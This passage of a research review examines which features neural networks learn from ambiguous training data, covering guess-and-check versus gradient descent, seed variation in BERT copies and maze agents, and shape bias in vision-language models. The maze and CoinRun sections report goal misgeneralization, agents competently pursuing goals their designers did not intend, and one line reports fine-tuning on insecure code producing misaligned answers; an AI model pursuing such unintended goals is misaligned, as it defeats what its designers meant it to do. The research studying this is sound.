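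The rankings in the table agree fairly well, but with only four features, some of that agreement could be chance. Two random orderings of four items match exactly one time in 24. The disturbance test and the parameter counts give rankings that differ by one swap of neighbouring features, and two random orderings would agree at least that well one time in six.

### Guessing the weights instead of training them

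A more direct test replaces gradient descent with guess-and-check, which draws random weights repeatedly until the network fits the training set. If the number of networks that follow each rule determines which rule training finds, guess-and-check should find the same rules.

One can calculate both in the linear model where colour's signal is three times as strong as shape's. The model fits the training set whenever 3w_colour + w_shape is positive, and it follows colour on a conflict example if 3w_colour − w_shape is also positive. If both weights come independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, every direction in the plane of the two weights is equally likely, so probabilities are proportional to angles. Both conditions hold in 143 of the 180 degrees that fit the training set. About 80 per cent of the random networks that fit therefore follow colour, and the rest follow shape.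 Networks trained by gradient descent from zero weights always follow colour. Abundance and training favour the same feature here, but training favours it much more strongly.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues made the comparison for real networks in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained a fully connected network a million times on 10,000 images of handwritten digits to tell even digits from odd ones, and each time recorded its answers on 100 test images. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible lists of answers. They then drew a million lists from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that approximates the answers very wide networks with random weights would give if they fitted the training set.

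In both samples, the same few tens of lists made up 90 per cent of the results. The lists that appeared in both accounted for 97.7 per cent of the training runs and 99.96 per cent of the random draws. The average error was slightly lower for the random draws, at 1.61 per cent, than for the training runs, at 1.88 per cent. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other architectures, data sets and optimisers. They conclude that most of the inductive bias comes from how weights map to functions, and that the optimiser has smaller effects.

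The agreement is impressive because there were about 10^30 possible lists of answers. But the test images came from the same source as the training images, so the experiment tested only ordinary generalisation. If the test set included conflict images, the colour rule and the shape rule would produce different lists, and the same method could estimate how often each list occurs.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, trained networks by actual guess-and-check and by other methods that need no gradients. With small training sets, these networks were about as accurate on test images as networks trained with SGD. Guessing is practical only for small sets, because a random set of answers fits 16 images with two classes once in 65,536 tries on average, and each further image doubles the number of tries needed.

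In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) traced much of that agreement to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights this large give large outputs, so once the network classifies the training images correctly, the loss is tiny and training nearly stops. With these starting weights and 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent test accuracy and guessing averaged 82.8 per cent. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners normally use, SGD reached 96.3 per cent. Guessing did not improve, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number does not change which class such a network picks.

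They also found that wider networks did better when trained with SGD but not when found by guessing, while deeper networks did worse with both methods. Evidently, only a small share of the networks that fit the training data classify these digits well, yet gradient descent finds them. They doubt that the comparison by Mingard and colleagues settles the question, because it relies on an approximation that requires infinitely wide networks.

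Theoretical results are also mixed. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied how well a matrix can be recovered from a few measurements when it is written as a product of several layers of weights. They proved that guess-and-check gets worse as the layers get wider, until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. With linear layers and suitably normalised weights, it approaches perfect recovery as the number of layers grows. Gradient descent did well in all their experiments.

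More favourable to guessing is a theorem by Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*. Suppose that a small network, with width w and depth d, can compute the right answers. A large network with width W and depth D can contain it in a great many ways, since the weights it does not need can vary. If one picks at random among the large networks that fit n training examples, the error on new examples is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

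wdWD / n.

The small network's size thus affects how well random guesses do, which gives some support to the idea that many networks follow rules that a small network can implement. The bound grows with W, so for a fixed amount of data it becomes useless in very wide networks, where Alexander and colleagues found that guessing did worst.

Like the experiment by Mingard and colleagues, the theorem concerns ordinary generalisation, so it can't be used to tell whether networks will learn colour or shape. To find out how many random networks follow each rule, researchers would have to run guess-and-check on an ambiguous training set, followed by a conflict test. This looks feasible with 16 images and two classes.

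### What the architecture contributes

Abundance, if it matters, depends on how the network is built. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined untrained networks with random weights. They evaluated each network, which took two numbers as input, at every point of a grid and treated the outputs as a grey picture. A smooth picture meant a simple function. They measured simplicity by the frequencies of the waves and the order of the polynomials needed to reproduce the picture, and by how far the outputs could be compressed.

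Nearly all random networks with ReLU units computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh or sine units, the functions became much more complex as depth or weight size increased. Residual connections and layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard mean and spread, lowered complexity, while width made no difference. Teney and colleagues also built a network whose weights set the strength of each wave directly. Its random functions looked like noise, and the team could not reproduce the success of guess-and-check with it.

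A rule's abundance therefore depends on more than the rule itself. Teney and colleagues compare this to picking random points on a plane, where choosing the coordinates uniformly at random gives a different scatter from choosing the angle and distance that way.

They also tested how this affects the use of colour, with images that each showed a handwritten digit beside a band of colour. Both the digit and the intensity of the colour predicted a number between 0 and 1. They trained small networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units and multiplied the input to every unit by a constant. With a small constant, untrained networks computed simple functions and trained ones relied on the colour. Trained networks learned the digit best with an intermediate constant and less well with a large one.

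So changing the architecture can change which feature a network uses, even when the data and the training procedure stay the same. This is the closest of these experiments to the thneeb question, but it does not show that abundance is the cause. The constant also multiplies the gradients of the weights in its layer, so changing it changes how fast those weights learn, although Teney and colleagues regard it as free of side effects on optimisation. In another experiment, they started gradient descent from a complex function in an architecture that favours simple ones, and training did not end in a complex function. This resembles the behaviour of the shape networks that drifted back to colour after a disturbance. Teney and colleagues accept that gradient descent has its own biases and leave open how these combine with the architecture's.

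### Different meanings of "easy"

In all these accounts, networks learn the easy feature, but the measure of ease differs. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, add another measure, the distance that the weights have to move during training. They changed one pixel in every training photograph in CIFAR-10, with the same position and colour throughout each category. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered photographs classified only 15.56 per cent of normal ones correctly, compared with 94.01 per cent after normal training. By the time it reached 90 per cent training accuracy, its weights had moved much less than those of a normally trained network.

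| A feature is easy if ... | Used by | What the ranking depends on |
|---|---|---|
| a boundary with few straight pieces separates the classes | Shah and colleagues | the data |
| its signal is large and little processing hides it | Hermann and colleagues | the data, including the scale of each input |
| its rule takes few bits to describe | Marty and colleagues | the data and the way of writing rules down |
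| a decoder can read it before training | Hermann and Lampinen | the data and the architecture |
| a few examples are enough to learn it | Feinman and Lake | the data, the architecture and the training |
| a small network can learn it | Scimeca and colleagues | the data, the family of networks and the training |
| many random weight settings implement its rule | Mingard and colleagues | the data, the architecture and the distribution of weights |
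| different images change the weights in similar ways | Jarvers and Neumann | the data, the architecture and the current weights |
| the weights need to move only a little | Wu and colleagues | the data, the architecture, the starting weights and the training |

Most of these measures agree for colour and shape in plain images, but they can disagree in other cases. Making colour's signal in the linear model ten times as strong as shape's, instead of three times, raises the share of random fits that follow colour from 80 to 94 per cent, but it doesn't make the instruction "go by colour" any shorter. Jarvers and Neumann's XOR colours were hard by the number of straight pieces but easy by the similarity of the weight changes.

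Area mattered for the coloured circles and squares, but it cannot explain why networks use the single pixel, which fills less than a thousandth of the picture. The pixel rule is short, and a network can implement it with only small changes to its weights. The pixel also always indicates the correct class, while even a good network misclassifies some normal photographs, so the ease of learning the rule may be only part of the reason networks use it.

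Distance does not easily explain another of Wu and colleagues' results. A network already trained on the normal photographs classified 99.52 per cent of the altered training photographs correctly, so it needed to change very little. But when the researchers trained it further on the altered photographs, it switched to using the pixel.

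## 2022 to 2025: maze agents and the effect of the random seed

Scimeca and colleagues trained each kind of network ten times from different random weights, and the networks relied on colour every time. In other experiments, changing only the random seed changed the rule that a network learned. For colour and shape, the best evidence of this comes from agents that search a maze for a yellow line, but language researchers had noticed the problem earlier.

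### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, a widely used language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started with the same pretrained weights, learned from large amounts of text, and differed only in the random starting weights of a small classifier on top and the order of the training examples. The examples were natural English sentences, not designed to be ambiguous.

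On new examples from the same collection, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1 per cent of the time on average. The experimenters then used sentence pairs that a copy would get wrong if it assumed that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. For example, "The nurse thanked the pilot" does not imply "The pilot thanked the nurse". On these pairs, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent and averaged 19 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

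The seed did not matter for some sentence pairs. When the first sentence was "The pilot was thanked by the nurse" and the second was "The pilot thanked the nurse", the shortcut again gave the wrong answer, and no copy got more than 4 per cent of such pairs right.

McCoy and colleagues think that many sets of weights fit the training data about equally well, so small random differences decide where training ends up. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis by Juneja and colleagues of the same 100 copies. The copies that relied on the shortcut and those that made some use of grammar lay in separate low-loss regions of weight space. Juneja and colleagues looked at straight lines between copies, so their result is compatible with the low-loss curve that Scimeca and colleagues found between colour and orientation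 networks.

### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues called the general problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that score alike on ordinary tests but behave differently elsewhere. They distinguish this from cases in which a shortcut predicts the training labels better than the intended feature. In those cases training favours the shortcut in every run, so the resulting models should all fail in the same way.

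One of their examples has only two adjustable numbers. In a standard model of an epidemic, the number of infected people, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D,

where N is the population, S the number of people who can still catch the disease, β the transmission rate and D the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. At the start, nearly everyone can still catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early data reveal this difference but not β or D separately.

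A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2. The model predicts that 30 per cent of the population will be infected at once at the peak with the longer infectious period, but less than 5 per cent with the shorter one. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

They found the same kind of problem in image classifiers when they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points and the average accuracy was only 19.7 per cent. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of which copies would do best on the pixelated ones.

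Although variation between seeds is good evidence of underspecification, agreement is not good evidence against it. Scimeca and colleagues' networks consistently relied on colour across seeds, even though the training images did not determine which feature to use. D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative because retraining with new seeds finds only some of the models that fit the data.

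### The yellow line and the yellow gem

The networks discussed so far all learned from labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions in an environment, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. The designer specifies the reward, but not what the agent should do at each step.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in computer-generated mazes. The agent saw each maze as an image and was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line somewhere in it. Colour and shape therefore both identified the goal in every training maze. The test mazes instead contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89 per cent of the time in a sample of 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to get there.

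If the designer wanted the agent to look for lines, this is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal its designer did not intend. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts this with capability misgeneralization, in which the agent becomes incompetent. An agent that got stuck in a corner of the test maze would show capability misgeneralization. As with shortcuts, whether behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization depends on what the designer intended.

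It is not obvious when a network's behaviour deserves to be called the pursuit of a goal. Langosco and colleagues propose a statistical test, which compares two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

The first sum runs over possible goals R, and the second over mechanical rules d for choosing actions. The weights η express how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward but p_agent is larger than p_device. In a small grid world, one agent reliably walked to where the goal had been during training, and the test gave a probability of more than 99.9 per cent that it was pursuing a goal. For an agent that got lost when its starting position changed, the probability was about 7 per cent. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation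 quickly becomes impractical as environments get larger.

They also demonstrated the effect in other games. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding obstacles. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin.

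Langosco and colleagues state that behaviour in each experiment was consistent across several seeds. For the maze, this consistency turned out to depend on the colour of the line.

### The same training, 100 times

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) first reports a flaw in the original test. The game shrinks its picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before passing it to the agent. In the largest mazes, this leaves only a few pixels for each object, and sometimes none. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished in about half and the gem in about a fifth. Ignoring a red line that the agent cannot see does not show a preference for colour, so the 89 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems.

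They therefore built a simpler maze. It was always five squares by five and had no dead ends, so the agent could reach either object without crossing the other. They redrew the objects in pure colours that stayed visible after shrinking. Training took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which made it practical to train more than 1,000 agents over the whole study.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line and changed only the seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. To check that an agent was still competent, they counted its steps. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, and one that moved at random needed 96.

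Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured an agent's preference by how often it reached one object before the other. Even an agent with a complete preference for the gem sometimes steps on the line on its way there. To find out how often this happens, they tested an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object about 20 per cent of the time. They therefore treat reaching an object first 80 per cent of the time as a full preference for it, 20 per cent as a full preference for the other object, and 50 per cent as no preference.

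Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original maze, but several had no preference and were still competent. When the experimenters replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went for the line, while others still chose the gem. An agent that follows colour should prefer the gem to a green line just as it does to a red one.

### Red, green and blue

The agent receives each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue light. Yellow has no number of its own because screens produce it by mixing red and green.

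| | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Black background | 0 | 0 | 0 |

During training, an agent can find the yellow line using the red channel, the green channel or both. Suppose it uses only green and the background is black. The red line then has the same value as the background in that channel, so the agent cannot see it and goes to the gem. In the other test, the green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training, since both have a value of 255 in the green channel. If the agent goes to the green line, it seems to follow shape in this test, even though it seems to follow colour in the test with the red line.

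An agent that uses only red should choose the red line over the gem, and the gem over the green line, but few agents in the main experiment chose the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the mazes' textured backgrounds were the cause. The colours in these backgrounds are not spread evenly over the three channels, which could make an object stand out more in one channel than in another. When the researchers trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike.

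These new agents allowed a direct check of the explanation. Given a red line and a green line, which differ only in colour, the agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference, presumably because they used both channels. If an agent's preferences depend on which channel it uses, the agents that preferred green to red should also be the ones that preferred the yellow gem to the red line. This was largely true, with the first preference explaining 56 per cent of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56).

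The remaining 44 per cent is too large to attribute to chance in the tests, because with 1,000 mazes per agent, the standard error of each preference is at most 1.6 percentage points. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned a preference for the line shape and a weaker preference for green.

Shape probably plays a larger part than the channel explanation implies. In the green channel, the yellow gem is exactly as bright as the green line, so an agent that looked only for brightness in that channel would not prefer either one. An agent that consistently goes to the line must also be responding to its shape or to something related, such as the number of bright pixels. The channel still determines which objects the agent can see.

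In a further experiment that supports this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line appeared in only one channel, so the agents had no choice of channel to make, and the researchers expected no goal misgeneralization. They then tested the agents with a yellow line and a red gem. Both objects have the full value of 255 in the red channel, so this test compares colour and shape more cleanly than the original did. About half the agents went for each object, and the researchers could not explain the result.

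### One agent in 512

In their largest experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, visible in all three channels. They tested every agent with 11 pairs of objects, again in 1,000 mazes per pair, and searched the results for unusual behaviour. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly competent. Another did worse than random movement when each of the two lines appeared in only one channel. Two agents seemed to ignore the blue channel, since they did not prefer the white line to a yellow one.

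A strong preference measured over 1,000 mazes is not a statistical accident, even though a search through so many results is bound to turn up something odd. The frequency of such agents is much less certain, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 90. If the rate is 1 in 512, an experiment with ten seeds, a common number in this field, has a 98 per cent chance of finding no such agent. The uniform results of Scimeca and colleagues therefore cannot rule out that an occasional network would have followed something other than colour.

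Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that their findings may apply only to toy problems. Objects in real images rarely have colours that fill one or two channels completely and leave the others empty. The simplified maze may also be too uniform for agents to learn anything general about shape, and the researchers would expect more complex agents to have genuine preferences between colour and shape. They say similar outliers might exist among the most advanced AI models, but point out that nobody could afford to train such a model hundreds of times to look for them.

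*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the training procedure instead. It covers agents from more than 100 procedures, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and treats the problem as predicting an agent's behaviour from its training. These predictions can only be probabilities when the seed alone can change the behaviour.

### Which data make the seeds agree

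The BERT and maze experiments don't explain why networks trained with different seeds sometimes learn the same rule and sometimes don't. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, traced the difference to the training data. They trained small transformers from random weights to turn English statements into questions. For example, "The dog will chase the cat that can swim" becomes "Will the dog chase the cat that can swim?" Two rules fit this example. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, while the hierarchical rule, which is the correct one in English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause.

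The two rules turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into different questions. The hierarchical rule gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?", while the linear rule gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" The question examples in the training data contained no sentences of this kind, so both rules fitted them perfectly. In the conflict test, a model that followed the hierarchical rule would score 100 per cent and one that followed the linear rule would score 0. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues had trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on an ambiguous set of this kind. Some types generalised the same way in every run, but others generalised differently from run to run.

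Qin and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and varied a second task, in which the model only had to repeat a statement. Some statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "The dog that can swim will bark", and others had one at the end. Every model performed perfectly on ordinary tests of the question task. The models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule when every statement to be repeated had its clause in the middle, but models failed to learn it with all 50 seeds when none did.

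The repeated statements did not show how to form a question, so the question task was as ambiguous as before. Qin and colleagues argue that middle clauses make it inefficient to predict a verb from the words just before it, which pushes the model towards representing the structure of the whole sentence. The hierarchical rule is then easily available. The 17-month-olds who learned four names for objects in the laboratory may have benefited in a similar way, since what they learned carried over to new objects and names.

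When the training data mixed the two kinds of statement, the results varied with the random seed. In some runs, accuracy on the conflict test swung up and down until the end of training, although accuracy on ordinary questions stayed constant. Qin and colleagues measured this instability as the average change in conflict-test accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. The stable runs all ended with conflict-test accuracy of either 100 or 0 per cent. For example, when 10 per cent of the statements had their clause at the end, some stable runs settled on one rule and some on the other.

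The variety of the statements mattered too. Qin and colleagues counted the different grammatical structures among the middle-clause statements. With fewer than 5, training was stable, but the models applied the hierarchical rule only to structures in their training data. Between 5 and 20, training was unstable and different seeds led to different rules. With 50 or more, the models reliably learned the hierarchical rule. But more variety did not always favour the hierarchical rule. When 99 per cent of the statements had their clause at the end, more variety in the remaining 1 per cent made the models settle on the linear rule.

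These were small models with a vocabulary of 72 words, and Qin and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to larger ones. Their findings suggest that the maze agents disagreed because nothing in their training favoured one channel much over the other. Textured backgrounds apparently made one channel more useful, and the agents' choices became more uniform, which fits this explanation.

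### Seeds in newer models

Results also fall into two clusters in larger language models. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that models of the same size can master a task or fail at it depending on the seed, and that size changes the odds. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) uses ten seeds for each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters, and confirms that such abilities appear suddenly and at random during training. These studies examine whether a model can do a task at all, not which of two rules it follows, but they show that an average over seeds can describe a model that hardly any run produces.

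Size may make models more alike in other respects. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models first became more similar and then diverged sharply. Later in training the larger ones slowly became similar again, but the smaller ones never did. The comparison averages over all words, so it could hide disagreement about the rare sentences on which two rules conflict.

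Most models are now pretrained on general data and then fine-tuned on a narrower task, and the seed can affect the result at either stage. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports on 278 models that differed only in their pretraining seed. Their final pretraining losses were within 5 per cent of one another, but after fine-tuning on the same task, their generalisation scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. The fine-tuning seed made much less difference, except for models on the border between generalising well and generalising badly. The 100 copies of BERT, by contrast, had identical pretraining and still differed widely. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger version of BERT five times, fine-tuned each result 20 times, and found that performance on the same kind of sentence test also varied with the pretraining seed.

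The point at which pretraining stops can also matter. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), the same fine-tuning on insecure code made some pretraining checkpoints of a model more likely to choose misaligned answers to other questions, and made other checkpoints slightly less likely to do so.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech-recognition model with six seeds. Every run started from the same weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the data and which units were randomly switched off during training. When tested on recordings like those used in training, the models' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On different kinds of recordings they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model that had been best on the first test was the worst.

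Extra data did not reliably make these models more alike. The variation between seeds rose when Ginjala and colleagues went from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings, then fell on most measures when they went to 960 hours and included more varied recordings. This fits the idea that variety matters more than quantity, but their attempt to separate the two used only six seeds and was inconclusive.

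## 2023 to 2026: large pretrained models and the rules they prefer

Most of the networks that relied on colour rather than shape started from random weights. Models in use today have usually been pretrained on large amounts of text or many images. They then learn a new task either through fine-tuning, which changes their weights, or from a few examples in a prompt, which leave the weights unchanged. They may well use a different feature from the one a network trained from scratch would use.

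### How much text it takes to prefer grammar

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, measured this effect in language models with 20 ambiguous tasks. In each task, a model had to sort English sentences into two classes, and two rules fitted the training sentences. One rule depended on grammar, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". The other depended on the surface of the sentence, such as whether it contains the word "the". These simplified sentences show the design:

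| Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| They were hoping that the vet left | yes | yes | training, class 1 |
| They hoped that a vet was leaving | no | no | training, class 0 |
| They were hoping that a vet left | yes | no | conflict test |
| They hoped that the vet was leaving | no | yes | conflict test |

Verbs in "-ing" occur in both classes, so looking for the ending is not enough. A model that follows the grammatical rule has to find the main verb.

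The team pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the published RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words. After fine-tuning each model on an ambiguous task, they scored it by the correlation between its answers on the conflict test and the grammatical labels. A score of 1 means that the model always followed grammar, and −1 that it always followed the surface rule. If a model makes the same number of errors on each class, its score is 2a − 1, where a is the share of its answers that follow grammar, so a score of 0.5 means that 75 per cent of them do.

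A model might ignore grammar because it cannot detect the grammatical feature. To check this, Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned every model on nine unambiguous tasks, each labelled by a single feature. Most models did almost perfectly. The main exceptions were models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words, which did badly on two of the four grammatical features. The researchers left out any ambiguous task whose features a model had failed to learn separately.

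Models could use a feature without preferring it. Those pretrained on 10 million words could already classify sentences by some grammatical features, but when a surface feature fitted the labels equally well, they mostly followed the surface feature, as did the models pretrained on 1 billion words. Only RoBERTa-base followed grammar with any regularity, and it still often followed the surface feature.

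The experimenters then replaced a few of the 10,000 training sentences with counterexamples, sentences from the conflict set labelled by the grammatical rule.

| Words of pretraining | Share of counterexamples at which grammar began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | change still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | change already under way with none |

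In one task, the surface feature was whether every word began with a capital letter, and the grammatical feature was an irregular past tense. RoBERTa-base needed only 10 counterexamples to adopt the grammatical rule, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100.

The preference also depended on the pair of features. Most models chose grammar over sentence length without any counterexamples, but strongly preferred capital letters to grammar. Capitals appear in every word, while a sentence's length can't be determined from any single word. Colour may have the same advantage over shape in an image, though Warstadt and colleagues did not test that.

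These results suggest that models need somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words of text to develop a preference for grammar. The upper figure is uncertain because only one model was trained on that much text. It also learned from news and web pages, while the others learned only from encyclopaedia articles and books, so the amount of text may not be the only reason it preferred grammar.

### Shape and texture in larger vision models

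Large vision models also tend to rely more on shape than small ones do. Google researchers trained ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, on about 4 billion images and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports that one version had a shape bias of 87 per cent on images in which shape and texture conflicted, the highest recorded for a vision model at the time. Most vision models score between 20 and 30 per cent on this test, and people score 96 per cent.

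ViT-22B differs from the older networks in architecture, size and data, so its score can't be attributed to any one of them. But transformers can evidently develop a strong preference for shape, even though Jarvers and Neumann's transformers learned nothing about shape from small training sets of grey rectangles.

Many current systems join a vision model to a language model. The vision model, called the encoder, turns an image into lists of numbers, and the language model uses these and the user's question to write an answer. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested a wide range of these vision-language models on the 2019 images that combine one object's shape with another's texture.

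When the models had to choose from a list of categories, their shape bias ranged from 52.9 to 73.8 per cent. When they wrote short captions instead, most scored in a similar range, although one fell to 38.2 per cent. These scores are far above the 22 per cent of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and well below the 96 per cent of humans.

Adding a language model to an image encoder changes the preference but does not reliably push it towards shape. Gavrikov and colleagues find that most of the combined models have a higher shape bias than CLIP ViT-L/14, a common encoder that scores roughly 60 per cent. But when they compared 11 models with the particular encoder each one used, five had a higher shape bias than their encoder and six had a lower one. Only four of the differences were statistically significant, two in each direction. Much of the gap between these models and the old ResNet-50 was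 already present in the encoders, though CLIP encoders themselves learn from pairs of images and captions.

The language model seems to determine whether the final answer follows shape or texture. In the models that could be examined more closely, the encoder passed on information about both, but the language model assigned almost all of the probability to one answer. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, an openly available model, the shape and texture answers were the two most probable in only 17.7 per cent of cases.

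If information about both features reaches the language model, changing the question might change the answer. Gavrikov and colleagues asked models to identify either the shape or the texture, and also used another language model to search for prompts that would raise or lower the shape bias as much as possible. The shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 ranged from 49 to 72 per cent depending on the prompt, with little change in how often it named either the shape or the texture category. Prompts generally moved models towards texture more easily than towards shape. The search used the test images themselves, so the range may not carry over to new images.

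A range of 23 points is large for a change of wording, but no prompt produced a complete switch. Instructions also had a limited effect on people in the 2019 study, where participants' shape bias fell only from 96 to about 70 per cent when experimenters told them to ignore shape and name the texture.

### Colour against shape with invented names

The thneebs differ in colour, so we can learn little about them from a preference for shape over texture. To compare shape with colour, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues photographed toy blocks in ten shapes and four colours, from several angles, for *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025). They tested Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o and a version of Claude, and took new photographs so that the pictures could not have been in the models' pretraining data.

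One of their tests closely resembles Cotra's. The model saw three objects of the same colour and shape, learned that they shared an invented name, and then had to say whether a new object had that name too. Some new objects matched only in colour and others only in shape. In another test, the model learned that a green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere was a "fep", and was then asked about a yellow cube or a green sphere. A third test used no names, and the model had to pick the odd one out from a group in which one object had an unusual colour and another had an unusual shape.

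On average, the models moderately preferred shape, whereas small networks trained from scratch on simple images preferred colour, even though the objects here were just as plain. The models' preference for shape was usually stronger when they were given photographs than when they were given descriptions such as "a red cube". In the odd-one-out test, Claude's preference was stronger with descriptions. GPT-4o's may have been too, but the difference was not statistically significant.

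Models also relied more on shape when the description mentioned shape before colour than when colour came first. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may be picking up people's tendency to say the more informative thing first. A photograph has no such order, which could explain part of the difference between the two formats.

When given text descriptions of a single category, Claude and GPT-4o did not extend its name to any object that matched the examples in only one respect. That answer also fits the examples, just as the rule "red and circular" fits the thneebs.

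In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with more elaborate objects. They used an image generator to draw 90 objects, a third of them unlike anything that exists, and then altered each picture in up to 20 steps. Each model saw the original object with an invented name and rated from 1 to 7 whether the altered object could have the same name.

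Changing the colour had almost no effect on the ratings from four of the models, which stayed close to 7. The fifth, Molmo2, rated recoloured objects below 5. Removing parts lowered the ratings to between 1 and 2 by the later steps. Thirty people rated some of the same pairs. They were also most sensitive to added, missing or deformed parts, but were much stricter. After ten steps of removing parts or deforming the shape, their average rating was below 3, while most models still gave between 4 and 6.

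Some of that leniency is unrelated to shape or colour. When the researchers showed one model, Qwen2-VL, two completely different objects, it still gave a rating of 6 in 30 per cent of cases. A high rating for a recoloured object is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the difference between the ratings for colour changes and shape changes is more informative. Even that difference depends on the size of the changes, and there is no common scale for comparing a new colour with a missing leg. Tür and colleagues changed one property at a time, so they measured how much an object could change before the model stopped accepting its name. Only Allen and colleagues tested the models on cases where colour and shape pointed to different answers.

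In all these tests the models' weights stayed fixed, whereas in Cotra's example the model learns by gradient descent. Malhotra and colleagues' pretrained ResNet-50 relied on colour after fine-tuning. A large vision-language model fine-tuned on red thneebs might do the same, or its pretraining might prevent this, and its answers to a prompt are not enough to tell which would happen.

### Prompts that fit two rules

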